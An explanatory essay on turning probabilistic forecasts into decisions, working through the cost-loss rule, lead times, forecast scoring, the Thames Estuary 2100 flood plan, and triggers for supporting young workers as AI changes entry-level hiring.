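# Using probabilistic forecasts of AI's long-run course to make decisions, and what happens when forecasts change the outcome

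## What a planner needs from a forecast

Probabilistic forecasts put numbers on how likely future events are, so that people can act before they know what will happen. Weather services and insurers have used them for decades. Governments, companies and research funders now want them for artificial intelligence (AI), where a new inspection body or training programme takes years to set up and estimates of what is coming differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under human direction, collects the main estimates of when AI will match people across most kinds of work. Estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power centre on the 2030s. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for machines that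 outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Some heads of AI companies expect such systems within one to four years.

### Four kinds of statement about the future

A date like 2047 can mean several things, and a measurable example makes them easier to tell apart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, records how long software tasks take human professionals, then estimates the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, which it calls the system's time horizon. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the measure uses 228 tasks, and GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, had a horizon of 4 minutes at 50% success. METR also publishes a stricter figure for 80% success. The example here is the date when an AI system will reach eight hours, a full working day, on the stricter figure.

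A forecast's probability takes into account everything the forecaster expects to happen, including how people will respond. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May of that year, the median AI expert gave a 50% chance of eight hours by 2030. The median superforecaster, a person selected for an unusually accurate record on short-range questions, said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037.

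A projection is a calculation of what follows from stated assumptions, which may or may not hold. In May 2026 METR reported an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, about 1.4 doublings short of eight hours. The two lead forecasters in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the doubling time of METR's measure at 4 and 4.5 months. At 4 months, the horizon would reach eight hours in October 2026. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of computing power used for research and training. If that rate halved, each doubling would take 8 months and the horizon would not reach eight hours until April 2027. Their model assumes that AI systems cannot speed up research without extra computing power.

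Climate science has the most settled vocabulary for forecasting. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) explains in its *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* that a projection becomes a forecast once someone labels it "most likely".

A scenario describes a course of events for planning, with or without a probability attached. The IPCC (2023) uses the word only for descriptions without a probability. One scenario for the eight-hour mark is that early in 2027 software firms hand day-long jobs to AI agents and cut the staff who check the results, and a fault then spreads through hospital systems before anyone finds it. The planner asks what would have to be in place by then.

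A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if a stated event or action occurs. In May 2026 a forecaster might have put the chance of reaching eight hours by the year's end at 60% if the large training runs went ahead and at 35% if governments halted them (both numbers are invented). Published forecasts often carry conditions that readers drop. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when AI would surpass human programmers, assuming no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply disruption. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median probability of 80% that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a median arrival year of 2050. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance implied by the median year gives a rough estimate of 40% by 2050.

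METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is the task length at which models succeed 50% of the time, the length at which they succeed 80% of the time is shorter, but it must be close to eight hours or already past it.

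A forecast of the time horizon can be right and still mislead a planner whose losses depend on messier work than the tasks METR measures. AI systems designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's internal data that horizons on real research work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

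### When to act: the cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have long had a way to turn a probability into a decision. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces it to work from 1922. Somebody faces a possible loss L and can prevent it by paying C in advance. Acting costs C whatever happens. Doing nothing costs L with probability p, so on average pL. Acting is cheaper when

C < pL, which is the same as p > C/L.

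The ratio C/L is the decision threshold. Suppose a ministry can pay £2 million for a team to inspect AI-written code in hospitals, and a fault like the one in the scenario above would cost £40 million. The threshold is 2/40, or 5%. The team is worth paying for if the probability of a fault is 8%, which makes the expected loss £3.2 million, but not if it is 3%, which makes the expected loss £1.2 million.

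The ministry does not need experts to agree on a probability, as long as their forecasts lead to the same decision. If its decision changes somewhere between 3% and 8%, a disagreement between those two figures matters far more than one between 10% and 60%, because both of the higher forecasts support the same choice.

The rule also explains why a planner should want a probability rather than a yes-or-no forecast. In studies of real users that Richardson lists, the ratio was 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for winter road gritting, so one yes-or-no forecast cannot serve both. In his example of rain forecasts five days ahead, a single yes-or-no forecast gave users with a ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the benefit of perfect foresight, but gave no benefit to those below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probabilities helped a much wider range of users because each could choose the probability at which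 to act.

Most measures prevent only part of a loss. In *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001) split the loss into a part that the measure can prevent and a part that it cannot. The user would bear the second part whether or not they act, so it doesn't affect the decision, and the threshold becomes C divided by the preventable loss. If the inspectors would avert only half the damage, the ministry should act above 2/20, or 10%. At 8%, acting would have an expected cost of £3.6 million (£2 million plus 8% of the remaining £20 million), against £3.2 million for doing nothing.

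Other measures make the event itself less likely, and a plain forecast is not enough to judge them. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance can infer little about whether a given action would change that chance. If the action lowers it from 20% to 15%, the expected saving is 5% of £40 million, or £2 million, and the action just breaks even. The official therefore needs two conditional forecasts, one of the chance with the action and one of the chance without it.

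The calculation assumes that every consequence has a price and that the decision-maker cares only about long-run averages. Its users acknowledge these limits, and Zhu and colleagues give loss of life as an example of something that a sum of money does not capture. AI raises a more serious problem. If the loss rises from £40 million to £40 billion, the threshold falls to 0.005%, far below any probability that a forecaster can distinguish from zero. Sarma and colleagues warn that such reasoning can justify almost any precaution. They add that the harms of acting too early, such as rules that favour large firms over start-ups or research that nobody pursues, are diffuse and easy to leave out of C. The rule is most useful when the cost and the loss are both estimates that people can argue about.

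### Lead time and the value of waiting

So far the ministry has chosen between acting now and never acting. It could also wait a year and look again. In this example, the cost is still £2 million and the loss £40 million, we again assume that the team would prevent the whole loss, and the probability of a fault is 10%, twice the threshold. No fault can occur in the first year. By the end of that year, an indicator (a quantity tracked over time to show which course events are taking) will either give a warning or not. There is a 20% chance of a warning, which would raise the probability of a fault to 46%, while the absence of one would lower it to 1%. Weighted by their chances, these two probabilities average to today's 10%.

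If the ministry waits, it pays 2 only when the warning comes, for an average cost of 0.4. Faults that arrive without warning add 0.8 × 1% × 40, or 0.32. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.72, compared with 2 for acting at once, so the ministry should wait even though the probability of a fault already exceeds its threshold for acting.

That result depends on lead time, the time between deciding on a measure and when it takes effect. If inspectors take two years to recruit and train, starting late may protect only some hospitals or none.

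| What the ministry does | Expected cost (£ million) |
|---|---|
| Starts now | 2.00 |
| Waits, and a late start still prevents the whole loss | 0.72 |
| Waits, and a late start prevents half the loss | 2.56 |
| Waits, and a late start prevents nothing | 4.00 |
| Spends 0.3 now on preparation, so that a late start works in full | 1.02 |

Waiting makes sense when evidence will arrive in time to use it. Otherwise, waiting amounts to deciding not to act. When a full early start looks too expensive, the practical choice is often the one in the last row, which is to shorten the lead time. Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach for workers who lose jobs to AI. Support can begin when displacement shows up in the data, but the laws, budgets and retraining capacity it depends on take years to prepare and have to be in place first.

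Waiting also goes wrong when the warning comes and nobody agrees what it means. A trigger guards against this by fixing in advance the indicator value at which a pre-agreed action begins. The capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies work in a similar way. Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic triggers for AI because systems have passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy, and because the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can specify beforehand. They would instead use indicators to prompt a reassessment. But reassessment takes time, and the table shows that spending a year on it after the warning could take the ministry from 0.72 to 2.56 or worse.

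### How to grade a forecaster

All these calculations assume that the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Zhu and colleagues describe weather models for which this fails. When half the simulations predict an event, it occurs only 40% of the time. With enough past cases, the forecaster can easily correct this by relabelling 50% as 40%. Without the correction, a user with a threshold of 45% would pay for protection that was not worth buying.

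The usual grade for a single forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For example, a forecaster might give 90% to a new AI model appearing by June, 60% to a national AI law by December and 20% to a new ban on chip exports. Of the three, only the model appears.

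- The model: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- The law: (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36
- The ban: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

The average score is 0.14. A forecaster who said 50% every time would have averaged 0.25. One who rounded the same forecasts to 100%, 100% and 0% would have averaged 0.33, because one miss at full confidence adds a full point to the total.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes 70% and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 100% would worsen that to 0.30, and saying 50% would worsen it to 0.25. The guarantee holds only if the forecast does not affect the outcome.

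A forecaster with a good average score can still do poorly on the events that matter most to a planner. Palmer and Richardson (2014) explain in *Decisions, decisions…!* that a standardised version of the Brier score equals the average value of the forecasts to users whose thresholds for acting are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Real thresholds cluster near 0. For heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions, Richardson's forecasts scored only 0.06 on this scale, yet the users who stood to gain most got about 60% of the benefit of perfect foresight. Anyone guarding against a rare disaster should ask for a forecaster's record on unlikely events in particular.

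No such record exists for AI in 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 11% chance that AI's impact by then will rank with the rise of humans. That forecast will be scored in 2040, long after the decisions it might inform, and a single outcome is almost no evidence of calibration. Sarma and colleagues add that skill on short, well-defined questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. The short-range evidence is mixed at best. The same survey's experts expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but Mythos came within 20 minutes of that before the survey had closed. A planner can at least ask for forecasts of intermediate steps that will resolve while there is still time to change course.

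### Forecasts that change their subject

People, firms and governments respond to predictions about themselves. A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the probability of what it forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives everyday examples of a self-fulfilling prediction and a self-defeating one. A video site that predicts you will like a clip displays it prominently, which makes you more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers there and fills it. Some predictions remain correct after everyone has reacted to them, and these are called fixed points. Performativity also makes forecasters' scores less reliable, because a forecaster can earn a good score by pushing events towards the prediction.

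Two questions therefore apply to each of the nine cases that follow, from the Thames flood defences to forecasts about AI itself. The first is which decision the forecast could change. A better forecast does not help the planner if every credible probability falls on the same side of the threshold for acting, or if too little time remains to act. The second is whether the forecast changes the outcome it describes. If it does, the planner has to ask whether the stated probability already accounts for people's responses to the forecast, including the planner's own.

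## The Thames flood plan: thresholds for a slow change

Nine major barriers and gates and 330 kilometres of walls and embankments protect London and the towns along the Thames Estuary. The best known of these defences, the Thames Barrier at Woolwich in east London, closes when a high tide or a North Sea storm could push water over the walls upstream. Twentieth-century engineers designed the defences for the water levels they expected. The sea has kept rising since, and nobody knows how fast it will rise over the next hundred years. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan. It lists what to build as the water rises and leaves the dates open to revision.

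Publishing a projection of the tide has no effect on the tide, which gives flood planners an advantage over most people who plan around forecasts. But the number of people and the value of the homes at risk have grown. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the Environment Agency's review of the plan's first ten years, reports 1.42 million people in the area, 14% more than in 2009, and homes worth £321 billion, 61% more.

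### Working back from the level at which a defence fails

Planners first work out the water level at which each defence stops giving enough protection. The Barrier and the walls downstream of it have to hold back storm tides, and the Barrier is high enough to protect central London against a tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year. The walls upstream only have to contain ordinary high tides, because the Barrier keeps storm tides out. If those walls are too low, the Barrier has to close more often. The Agency has set a limit of 50 closures a year on average, because more would leave too little time for maintenance and would disrupt shipping. It uses the average height of spring tides, the highest of the regular tides, to predict when closures will reach that limit.

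The next step is to list the measures that could follow. The Environment Agency can raise the walls upstream and downstream of the Thames Barrier. For the Barrier itself, the Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* gives seven options. Engineers could improve the existing Barrier, with or without four new areas for storing flood water. They could build a new barrier with one set of gates further downstream, at Long Reach or Gravesend Reach. Or they could build one with two sets of gates and locks for ships, at Long Reach, Gravesend Reach or Woolwich.

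Planners then estimate when the water will reach the critical level under each scenario, and subtract the lead time. If the sea rises at a steady rate,

years until the decision = (margin ÷ rate of rise) − lead time.

Suppose a wall has 30 cm of margin left and its replacement would take 25 years to plan, approve and build (the numbers are invented).

| Rate of rise | Margin lasts | Decision due | Rise seen by then |
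|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mm a year | 50 years | in 25 years | 15 cm |
| 10 mm a year | 30 years | in 5 years | 5 cm |
| 12 mm a year | 25 years | now | none |
| 15 mm a year | 20 years | 5 years ago | none |

Going from 6 to 10 mm a year shortens the life of the wall by 40% and the time left to decide by 80%. The last column shows why a fixed water level is a poor trigger. A planner who waited until the sea had risen 15 cm would act just in time at 6 mm a year but ten years late at 10 mm. The trigger has to account for the rate of rise as well as the level.

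An error in the starting level also moves the date. If the wall had 5 cm less margin than its owner thought, and the water were rising 6 mm a year, the decision would fall about eight years earlier. The Agency had to correct its starting levels in 2021. Its new estimate of today's spring tides was higher, which brought the upstream deadline closer. Its new estimate of today's extreme storm tides was lower, which by itself would have allowed a later start downstream.

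### The scenarios and the 2023 update

At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, the sea rose by about 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018 but by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. The Agency plans for the highest scenario in the official 2018 climate projections, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. About 10 cm of that had happened by 2018, so the sea would have to rise by an average of nearly 13 mm a year for the rest of the century. The Agency gives no probability for this scenario and says only that it lies within the range of possible outcomes. It also tests the plan against other rates. The 2012 edition included an extreme case in which the highest water levels rose by 2.7 metres by 2100.

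A later study by the Met Office and the University of Bristol projects a sea-level rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres around Britain's coasts by 2100, according to Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026). The two figures may use different starting years or cover different stretches of coast, but the Agency is clearly planning for a faster rise than the study projects. The cost-loss rule supports that caution, because wasting some money by raising a wall ten years early is better than risking a flood in part of London by raising it ten years late.

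The Environment Agency reviews ten indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. Some indicators are physical, such as sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, erosion and the condition of the walls. Others cover how often the Barrier closes, how many people and properties lie behind the defences, and public attitudes to flooding. When projections change, the Agency moves the deadlines but keeps the required heights. Experts can therefore agree on what to build even if they disagree about how fast the sea will rise.

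The first full update, in 2023, changed three of the main dates.

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream walls | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise upstream walls | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose what follows the present Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have that choice working, and raise downstream walls again | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream walls again | 2100 | 2090 |

Faster sea-level rise explains only part of this. The upstream deadline moved because the Environment Agency adopted a higher projection and a higher starting level. The other changes reflect longer planning times, which a better climate forecast would not have revealed. London will still need a new or improved Barrier by 2070, but the choice now has to be made 30 years before then instead of 20 because, according to the Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, planning and approval have to fit in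 before construction begins. Downstream, the Agency raised its allowance for planning the work from 5 years to between 10 and 15.

### Pathways and robust decisions

The Agency calls its method an adaptive pathways approach. The fullest early account is *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), in which Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues worked through an example from the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. Planners first identify each measure's adaptation tipping point, the conditions under which it no longer meets its objective. A wall might reach that point after 50 cm of sea-level rise, whether the rise takes 40 years or 90. Planners use scenarios to estimate when the tipping point will arrive, then work out which measures could replace the first. They draw the resulting sequences like an underground railway map, with each measure as a line and each tipping point as a station where the planner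 has to change. They compare the routes on cost and side effects, choose one to start with, and decide which indicators would prompt a switch.

The map also shows which early choices rule out later ones. The Agency expects to need a barrier with two sets of gates and locks by 2120, because raising the upstream walls a third time would change the riverside too much. It can't yet justify the cost of one. But engineers could later add a second set of gates to a new single-gated barrier, or convert the existing Barrier, so none of the cheaper choices for 2070 rules out having two sets later.

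Keeping routes open takes money and space. A new barrier would need land on the riverbank, where demand is high, and the Agency says it will need rights to the land for every option until it has chosen one. It has marked out search areas of 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend Reach.

Robust decision making, a method from RAND, addresses the slightly different problem of how to choose a strategy when nobody can agree on the probabilities. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes propose testing each candidate strategy in many computer-generated futures to find those where it does badly. Analysts then revise the strategy and test it again. They judge it by its regret, which is how much more it costs in a given future than the best strategy for that future.

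A small invented example shows how this works. The costs are in billions of pounds and include flood damage.

| Strategy | Sea rises slowly | Sea rises fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a new barrier now | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Wait for clear evidence | 8 | 60 | 40 |
| Secure land and finish the design now | 10 | 24 | 4 |

Waiting is cheapest if the sea rises slowly, and building now is cheapest if it rises fast. Preparing costs only a little more than the cheapest option in either case, and it has the lowest expected cost if the probability of a fast rise is between about 5% and 71%.

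The method's weakness is that analysts have to decide which futures to include. Suppose they add a third, in which the sea rises too fast for later building to keep up, even with preparation. In that future, preparing costs 70 and building now costs 20. The largest regret from preparing becomes 50, and building now looks best. Xinhua reports that the Met Office and Bristol researchers considered a "reasonable worst-case scenario", with unstable ice sheets, in which the sea around Britain rises by more than 15 metres by 2300. If planners counted each strategy's regret in that future, it would outweigh the regret in all the others. Planners still have to judge which futures are credible enough to plan for, even if they never write down a probability.

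### Noise, delay and sudden change

Some of the plan's indicators are too noisy to give a timely warning. Between mid-2013 and mid-2014 the Barrier closed 50 times, which is the limit the Agency has set for the long-run annual average. A trigger based on a single year would have gone off then, although the Barrier has closed only about five times a year on average since 1982. Averaging over the previous ten years would smooth out such spikes, but it would lag a steady upward trend by four or five years. In 2021 the Agency found no statistically significant increase in closures. It also found that 93% of the river flows it analysed had increased over 30 years, but it could not tell whether the increases were due to chance.

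The Agency says the trend in closures will become easier to detect as sea-level rise accelerates. With a 30-year lead time, though, the trend could become clear only after the decision is due. In practice the Agency sets its deadlines from projections. Brand and Haigh describe a tool that simulates many possible sequences of tides, storm surges and river flows and gives a minimum, average and maximum number of closures for future years. This gets around the noise, but the accuracy of the dates then depends on the model and its assumptions. One assumption is that by 2040 tide forecasts will always be accurate to within 20 cm. If they aren't, the Barrier will close more often as a precaution, and the upstream walls may need raising sooner.

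Regular reviews can also become a way of putting off hard choices. In 2012 the Agency favoured two options, improving the Barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. By 2023 it had found that the options were closer in costs and benefits than it had thought, and it kept all of them open, so the choice was wider after a decade of study than before it. In e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, Cloke points out that the present Barrier came 31 years after the flood of 1953. The Agency replies there that it will reappraise the options ahead of its 2030 review, may drop some of them, and will decide by 2040. It has already brought that deadline forward once. The Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)* sets work for the years before the decision, including an investment strategy by 2025 and a land plan by 2030. This work is the strongest safeguard against further delay,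 because outsiders can see whether the Agency has done it.

Sudden change is harder to plan for. If the sea rises at 6 mm a year for ten years and then at 15 mm a year, the wall with 30 cm of margin will have 24 cm left after the first ten years, enough for another 16. A planner who has reasonably waited until then, and who still needs 25 years to build, will finish nine years late even if they spot the change on the first day. More frequent reviews would therefore not solve the problem, but a shorter lead time would. If the land and the design were ready and construction took 15 years, the new defence would open with a year to spare. The Agency also protects itself by planning for the highest official scenario from the start, so its dates already allow for part of any acceleration.

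The Barrier may also wear out before the sea overtops it. Heavier use than expected has sped up its deterioration. *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, by Rosanes, cites a Financial Times report in which senior Agency officials said that London could need a replacement between 2050 and 2060. The officials put the cost at £20 billion or more and said construction could take up to 30 years. *Before the flood* also quotes Haigh as fairly confident that the Barrier can last until 2050 or 2060, provided the Agency stops closing it for river floods, improves its forecasts and raises London's walls. The Agency plans to stop closing it for smaller river floods by 2035. But it maintains only 12% of the estuary's fixed defences itself, and Rosanes reports doubts inside the Agency that it can get enough landowners to raise the upstream walls.

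The Agency's published date for a replacement is still 2070. If the officials are right that the Barrier will last until sometime between 2050 and 2060 and that building another takes 30 years, the decision has to be made between 2020 and 2030. Deciding in 2040, in time for 2070, would leave London relying on a worn-out Barrier for 10 to 20 years.

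## AI and entry-level jobs: choosing a trigger when the evidence is noisy

If AI takes over office work, job losses could also build up over years. A government could then follow the Thames planners and tie help for workers to a trigger. But while the Environment Agency knows why the river is rising, economists disagree about whether AI is why young people are finding it harder to start a career, and the cause affects what kind of help would work.

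### What the 2026 studies measured

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen use records from the payroll company ADP to track between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American workers each month. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in those two groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three.

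The 19% is therefore a gap between two groups, and about half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, while the number of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 2%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, without laying more of them off.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for AI's effect on unemployment and found no significant rise in any of their comparisons. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, and studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They compared the summer of 2026 with the four summers before it, and recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Unemployment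 among recent graduates runs nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so a trigger that compared June with April could go off every year. The 2026 summer rate was 7.3%, according to Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*, a Greek news report on the study. The range for earlier summers since 2022 was 6.3% to 7.8%, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*.

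The official unemployment rate excludes graduates who want a job but have stopped looking or have not started. Counting them adds nearly two percentage points to the rate, but Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase in 2026.

Both studies can be right. A graduate who fails to get a junior programming job may take a job in a less exposed occupation and never be counted as unemployed. The results also differ because ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the household survey is too small to give precise figures for young workers in particular occupations. Someone choosing between the two indicators has to decide whether the help is meant to address lost income, which unemployment tracks, or lost routes into a profession, which the employment gap tracks.

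The choice of formula can also determine whether a trigger is met. Earlier editions of the Stanford study led with an estimate that adjusted for changes at each firm, which gave a decline of 13% in the data to July 2025. The latest edition leads with a simpler comparison, which gives 15% for the same data. The change is reasonable because the simpler comparison needs fewer modelling choices. But a law with a 14% trigger would have provided help only if it used the simpler comparison.

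### How much of the gap is due to remote work

The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, find a rank correlation of 0.77 between exposure to AI and exposure to remote work. Remote work could reduce junior hiring even without AI, because managers find it harder to supervise beginners at a distance and beginners learn more slowly away from colleagues.

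To separate the two, Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They first estimated how well each kind of exposure alone predicted the fall in the share of new hires going to junior workers, then put both into the same calculation. The figures below are percentage-point changes in that share for a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure.

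| Exposure | Comparison | Estimated alone | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work | Across occupations | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| AI | Across occupations | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Remote work | Within firms | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| AI | Within firms | −1.59 | −0.45 |

The AI estimate shrinks by about 70% once the calculation includes remote work, while the remote-work estimate barely changes. Firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors than similar firms that did not. Others have reached the same view using different evidence. Lambert and Schindler cite an estimate by Emanuel and colleagues that remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since 2019. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before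 ChatGPT came out.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen 17.9 points relative to the least exposed fifth, and adjusting for remote work reduced the difference to 15.2 points. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees had a larger effect, cutting the estimate to 9.1 points. Adjusting for education, remote work and interest rates together left 8.0 points, with a standard error of 5.7, which is too imprecise to rule out zero. The education result is hard to interpret. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge people learn at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

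The two teams also measured different things. The Stanford team counted young Americans in work up to June 2026, while Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of new hires in four countries up to 2025. Remote work doesn't easily explain why the Stanford gap widened from 15% to 19% in the last eleven months of data, long after the pandemic shift to working from home, though firms may take years to change how they hire. Lambert and Schindler could observe which firms offered remote work but had no comparable data on which firms used AI. Without such data, a planner can't say whether AI accounts for most of the gap or only a little of it.

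The cause of the gap matters more for some kinds of help than for others. Lambert and Schindler suggest that wage subsidies or tax changes might be needed if the cause is AI, whereas better supervision and training for juniors might be enough if it is remote work. A trigger based on the whole gap could therefore start an expensive subsidy for a problem that managers could fix. A trigger for income support doesn't require an estimate of AI's share, because a graduate without a job has to pay the rent whatever the cause.

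### False alarms and late help

Even when people agree on the cause, readings vary by chance. Suppose AI opens a gap that grows from zero by 2 points a year, readings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and help takes two years to set up (these numbers are invented). If the trigger is 4 points, the gap reaches it after two years and help arrives two years later, when the gap is about 8 points. If the trigger is 2 points, help arrives a year earlier, when the gap is about 6 points. An unusually high or low reading could move either date.

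The 2-point trigger allows an earlier date but causes more false alarms. Suppose AI has opened no gap and errors are normally distributed. The 4-point trigger is then 4 ÷ 1.5 = 2.67 standard deviations above the truth, and 0.4% of readings would reach it. The 2-point trigger is only 1.33 standard deviations above the truth, and 9% of readings would reach it. The difference grows with the number of readings. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a dashboard that tracks employment by age and AI exposure every month. Over twelve independent monthly readings, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 4.5% with the 4-point trigger and 68% with the 2-point trigger.

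Averaging reduces this kind of error. The mean of four independent readings has half the standard deviation of one, so a 2-point trigger on the mean would have a false-alarm chance of 0.4%, the same as a 4-point trigger on single readings. With monthly data, the delay would be about six weeks. In practice, averaging would help less, because ADP's panel follows the same firms each month and anything unusual about them carries over from one reading to the next.

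Averaging more readings doesn't correct a mistake about the cause. If remote work permanently added 2 points to the gap and AI added nothing, the chance of a false alarm on a single reading would rise from 0.4% to 9% with the 4-point trigger and from 9% to 50% with the 2-point trigger. With the 2-point trigger, the chance would stay at 50% however many readings the government averaged.

### Triggers built for recessions

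Governments and economists already have triggers for unemployment, but they designed them for sudden downturns. In 2019 the American economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending payments to households automatically when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises at least half a point above its low over the previous twelve months. Economists now call this threshold the Sahm rule and use it mostly as a sign that a recession has begun. Unemployment crossed the threshold in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed. Sahm attributed part of the rise to more people looking for work, so even a well-tested indicator can leave it unclear why unemployment rose.

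The US Extended Benefits programme pays extra weeks of unemployment benefit in states that meet a trigger. Under the main trigger, the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are claiming benefit must average at least 5% over 13 weeks, and must be at least 20% higher than the average for the same weeks of the previous two years. States can also adopt other triggers.

Neither design suits a slow change, because both compare the present with the recent past. If AI raised unemployment by 0.4 points a year, the Sahm rule would never go off, even though unemployment would be 4 points higher after ten years. Extended Benefits has the same weakness. If the insured rate had climbed by half a point a year to reach 5%, the average for the previous two years would be 4.25%, and the second part of the trigger would require 5.1%. The comparison can also end help too soon. After the 2008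 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it was no longer high compared with the previous two years, so Congress temporarily let states use the previous three years instead.

Measuring from a fixed date, such as November 2022, would catch a slow rise. It would also pick up every other change since then, including the lasting effects of remote work, so separating out AI's effect becomes more important as time passes.

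A second problem with Extended Benefits is that its main trigger counts only people who claim unemployment benefits, and new graduates with no work history usually can't. If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, as the Stanford data suggest, the trigger would count few of the people affected first.

Sarma and colleagues suggest some triggers based on what AI systems can do. If AI came to automate more than 50% of AI research, for example, planners would have to revise scenarios that assume slow progress. Such a trigger could be met well before any job losses, which would give more time to prepare. It is better suited to starting a review than to starting payments, because an official who knows that AI can do a job still doesn't know how many firms will stop hiring people for it.

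### Waiting for evidence or preparing first

The 2026 evidence gives some support to Sarma and colleagues' view that help for workers can wait until displacement shows up. Graduate unemployment is within its usual range, new payroll readings arrive every month, and better data on firms' use of AI could show which remedy is needed. A government that subsidised junior hiring now might spend heavily on jobs that firms would have filled anyway.

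But if setting up takes two years, two graduating classes get no help. Lambert and Schindler note that a poor start can damage the careers of a whole cohort, and that firms lose their future supply of experienced staff. Later support would not fully undo either harm. The choice looks better if the government separates preparation from payment, as in this continuation of the example.

| Rule | Gap when help arrives | False-alarm chance per reading |
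|---|---|---|
| Start everything at 4 points | 8 points | 0.4% |
| Start everything at 2 points | 6 points | 9% |
| Prepare at 2 points, pay from 4 | 6 points | 9% for preparation, 0.4% for payment |
| Prepare now, pay from 4 points | 4 points | 0.4% for payment |

The third rule is as fast as the second, and most of its false alarms cost the government only the preparation. The fourth is faster still, but the government pays for preparation even if AI never opens a gap. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what preparation involves. Legal authority to spend, eligibility rules and access to payroll data are cheap and would be useful whether AI or remote work caused the gap. Retraining is harder to prepare, because a course designed in 2026 may teach work that AI can do by 2028.

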